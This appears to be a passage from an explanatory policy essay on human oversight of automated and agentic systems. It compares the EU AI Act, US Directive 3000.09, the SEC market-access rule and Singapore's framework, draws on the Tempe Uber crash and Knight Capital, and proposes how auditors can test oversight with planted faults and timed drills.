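These duties do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). Late technical standards were a key reason, according to Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) in *Regulating AI Agents*. They also point out that an AI agent is not necessarily high-risk, so Article 14 may never apply to an ordinary coding agent. The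 Act also excludes military systems and leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own legislation.

The main text on American autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It regulates bounds more directly than the AI Act does. A weapon must complete an engagement within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or ask the operator before continuing. Operators need training and clear procedures for switching functions off. Three senior officials must approve most kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use, and a substantial change to the algorithms, targets or environment requires a new approval. Supervised systems that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles are exempt from these approvals.

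The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Arms Control Association notes that it does not define "appropriate". The directive does not require a person to watch every weapon while it operates. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in June that a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, had ordered an update within 90 days, so newer wording may have replaced the 2023 text.

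The SEC's 2010 market-access rule for US trading firms relies mainly on automatic bounds. A firm that sends orders to an exchange must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price or size suggests a mistake. The firm's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and access before they deploy it, and choose the points at which a person must approve an action.

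| Rules | Bounds | Ability to stop | The person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Mostly left to providers and deployers | A stop procedure that leads to a safe state | Competence, training, authority and support |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Limits on time, area and other conditions | Clear procedures for switching functions off | Trained operators, and senior approval for most autonomous weapons |
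| US market-access rule | Automatic limits on orders | Automatic blocking, with no stop button specified | Yearly certification by the chief executive |
| Singapore's framework | Limits on tools, access and autonomy | Ways to take a faulty agent offline | Named responsibilities and approval points |

None of the four sets a minimum time for a person to react, whereas Regulation 157 gives the driver of a self-driving car at least 10 seconds. For fast systems, the market-access rule is the best model, because it works even if nobody reacts. But it depends on having something easy to count that regulators can cap, such as the value of an order. They can't write a similar cap for unfair hiring decisions, which is probably why the AI Act relies so heavily on people.

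### Doubts about stop buttons and rollback

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that kill switches and rollback will work on AI agents. A kill switch shuts a system down after certain events, so someone has to anticipate those events, but an agent may meet situations that nobody imagined. Rollback returns a system to a safe earlier state, which is impossible after an irreversible action. They call it naive to assume, as Article 14 seems to, that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse it.

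The objection to kill switches is too broad. A switch can respond to an outcome whatever its cause, as a daily cap on refunds does. A person who can stop the system can also react to something new, if they notice it in time. The objection to rollback is harder to answer because irreversible actions cannot be rolled back, so people have to forbid or approve them beforehand. Article 14 leaves that choice largely to the provider.

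Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that, although providers must specify oversight measures, deployers have no clear duty to implement them. This gap may be smaller than they suggest, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions. It also preserves deployers' freedom to organise resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures", which seems to imply that they will implement them. A court may eventually have to decide whether deployers have this duty.

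A company that builds an agent on somebody else's model needs detailed information about the model to explain its limits to overseers. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act doesn't require the model's developer to disclose enough.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In a 2024 paper, Sarah Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively:

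- **Causal power:** the person can change what the system does and limit its effects.
- **Access to knowledge:** they can find out what they need to know about the system and the situation.
- **Self-control:** they are able to make a decision and act on it.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to do what the role is for, which is to reduce risk.

Suppose an online shop names one employee as the supervisor of 20 refund agents. The employee has a working stop button. When payments rise, the screen shows the total but not the claims behind it, and the money leaves 30 seconds later. The employee also answers customers' calls, and a manager complains whenever refunds are late.

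This supervisor has power over future payments but hardly any over those about to go out. The screen doesn't show the information needed to distinguish fraud from a faulty product. Constant interruptions weaken self-control, and the manager's complaints give even a conscientious employee a reason to leave the agents running. The shop could show an inspector a working button, but to make the oversight effective, it would have to display the claims, hold payments for longer and stop penalising delays.

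John McDermid of the University of York adds that the person overseeing a system should have a source of knowledge other than the system. A judge who receives a recommended sentence can consult case law, but a supervisor who has only the agent's own account may just click "OK". McDermid concludes that in such cases there needs to be stronger evidence that the system itself is safe.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions for effective oversight also make an overseer morally responsible. If so, a company that gives its supervisor too little power or information weakens both the oversight and its case for blaming the supervisor afterwards. However, the conditions are matters of degree and do not specify how much time or information is enough.

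### How required oversight can give false assurance

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in a 2022 paper. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require of them. The policies can then make matters worse by giving a false sense of security about flawed algorithms and letting agencies and suppliers avoid accountability. Green proposes requiring agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the task and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public could then review the agency's case.

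Much of Green's evidence concerns officials who receive advice from an algorithm rather than supervise an agent that acts. But Anthropic's experiment suggests that his concern applies to agents too, because testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. All of those sessions would have counted as supervised under a rule requiring approval.

Companies may also satisfy an oversight rule with very little evidence. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that naming a human in the loop does not show that anyone is really supervising. They want the company to explain which risks the person addresses and why the arrangement is sufficient.

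After an accident involving an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if they supervised it only in name, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the crash of Air France 447, after which public attention centred more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had contributed to them.

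### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise the car.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her and was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected the danger about 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms. An alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

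The NTSB found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and its lack of measures against complacency. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. Its managers could review recordings of operators' behaviour but rarely did.

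In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family.

The operator in the Tempe crash was only partly powerless. Vasquez had working brakes and a view of the road, unlike the shop's employee, who had 30 seconds and no information. But Uber had asked one person to watch, for hours, a car that usually drove well, which people are known to do badly. It had also chosen the braking delay and removed a backup. The criminal case addressed Vasquez's failure but not those decisions, so Vasquez may have taken too much of the blame despite being at fault.

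In the Knight Capital case, by contrast, the SEC fined the firm $12 million, and its order did not penalise the technician who had missed a server. That seems the better outcome, because a sound process would have caught one person's mistake.

### Why a named person still matters

Despite these criticisms, there are reasons for companies to keep naming supervisors. Someone has to deal with events that no rule covers, and stopping a profitable system takes authority. Outsiders also need to know whom to call. During San Francisco's power cut, the mayor called Waymo's chief executive, but most drivers stuck behind a robotaxi could not have done that. Finally, a person who will be held responsible for the result has a reason to demand better information beforehand.

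Naming a responsible person helps only if that person has the authority to act. NSPM-11 bars AI from embedding ideological bias or enabling unauthorised surveillance, and Small Wars Journal reports that commanders "at every level" remain personally accountable for these obligations. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as placing accountability in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. A senior commander may be able to reject a system or demand tests, but a junior one probably can't inspect a model for hidden bias and could easily become a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

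Holding supervisors accountable for an autonomous system may make it safer if they have the power to narrow its bounds, insist on more staff or decline to run it. When they have none of these powers, holding them accountable mostly protects their employer.

### Moving responsibility to those who set the bounds

There is a strong case for placing more responsibility on the people who choose the limits, because they usually have days to decide, while the supervisor may have seconds. A mistake in a limit also repeats until somebody corrects it. McDermid reaches a similar conclusion from engineering. If nobody has the time, knowledge or skill to override a system, people control it through the decision to deploy it, so that decision needs the closest scrutiny.

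Moving all responsibility there would go too far, because a supervisor with good information can still ignore it. It is better to ask who could have known about the problem and had the power to prevent it. Here are four versions of a fraud against the refund agent:

| What happened | Who should mainly answer |
|---|---|
| A clear alarm went off, and the supervisor ignored it for an hour | The supervisor |
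| The supervisor stopped the agent within 10 minutes, but it could pay out $1,000 a minute | The owner who allowed that rate |
| The owner set a sensible cap, but the software did not enforce it | The software's provider |
| The owner asked for a lower cap, and a director refused | The director |

Responsibility is hard to assign mainly because several people and companies often shape one bound. A model's developer trains the agent, another company builds a product on it, and a customer adjusts the permissions. Gardhouse and colleagues expect this to make incidents hard to trace, since the cause may lie in how the parts interact. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate a serious incident but has no specific duty to report the findings. Companies may also try to blame whoever entered the limit, which would only move the moral crumple zone to another junior employee.

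Good records make that harder. Manheim and Homewood propose a template for documenting each method of supervision. It covers the risks the method addresses, the human involvement, the conditions it depends on, how it can fail and when someone will review it. A record of a bound should also identify who chose it, on what evidence, and who could have changed it. An invented entry for the refund agent might look like this:

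| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limit | $50 for each refund |
| Chosen by | The head of payments |
| Evidence | 3,000 test refunds of up to $50, with 12 errors |
| Option rejected | A $20 limit, which would have sent staff more claims than they could check |
| Who can change it | The supervisor may lower it; only the head of payments may raise it |
| Conditions it depends on | One agent is running, a supervisor is on duty, and the bank can cancel payments for 24 hours |
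| Known weakness | Many small false claims |
| Next review | In six months, or sooner if the model or any condition changes |

The conditions need particular attention because they can change even when nobody changes the limit. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who could take over. If a family starts using the car to transport children without an adult, that protection disappears, even though the software is the same.

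A company should keep this record for as long as the limit is in force. Article 26 requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but logs mostly show what the system did, not why somebody thought a limit was safe. At Knight, unused code from 2003 caused the losses in 2012, and investigators could not have learned from six months of logs why the code was still there.

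### Testing whether oversight works

An auditor can test supervision directly instead of accepting a job title or a written procedure as proof. One method is to plant harmless faults. For example, the auditor could mix 30 fake fraudulent claims, with payments disabled, into the supervisor's normal work across different shifts, including some near the end of a long day. The auditor should also include legitimate claims that look suspicious, to measure false alarms.

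If the supervisor catches 24 of the 30, the measured catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 61% and 92%. A small test is enough to reveal very poor oversight, but not to establish that oversight is excellent.

Timed drills test the whole response, including the phone call at night and the stop command. The refund agent's alarm goes off when losses reach $2,000. If the automatic stop fails, losses grow by $100 a minute, so people have 60 minutes to stop the agent before losses reach the owner's limit of $8,000. In five unannounced drills on a test copy, they take 38, 45, 52, 58 and 71 minutes. The average of 53 minutes is within the limit, but the slowest response would have let losses reach $9,100.

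The owner could speed up the response or set the alarm to go off earlier. To allow for 71 minutes, the alarm would have to go off at $8,000 − 71 × $100, or $900. That is still well above the shop's busiest normal hour of $400, so it should cause few false alarms. A drill should end only when payments have stopped, including any already in the queue.

Records of real interventions can show problems that a drill misses. If someone approved 400 claims in an hour, they had an average of nine seconds for each, whatever the procedure required. An auditor should also check what happened after a supervisor stopped the system unnecessarily. If the company reprimanded the supervisor, others will hesitate to stop the system.

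The auditor can't judge supervision by the number of interventions alone, and should compare the record with faults found in other ways, such as through customers' complaints. At Uber, even a simple check of the recordings might have revealed operators using their phones before anyone was hurt.

Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate or response time, so a company could meet its wording without testing for either. Manheim and Homewood point out that firms have incentives to hide failures or avoid searching for them, and suggest that outside review may be necessary. Regulators could ask for the results of planted faults and drills instead of an organisational chart. They would also need to choose some of the tests themselves, or companies could practise for the faults they expect.
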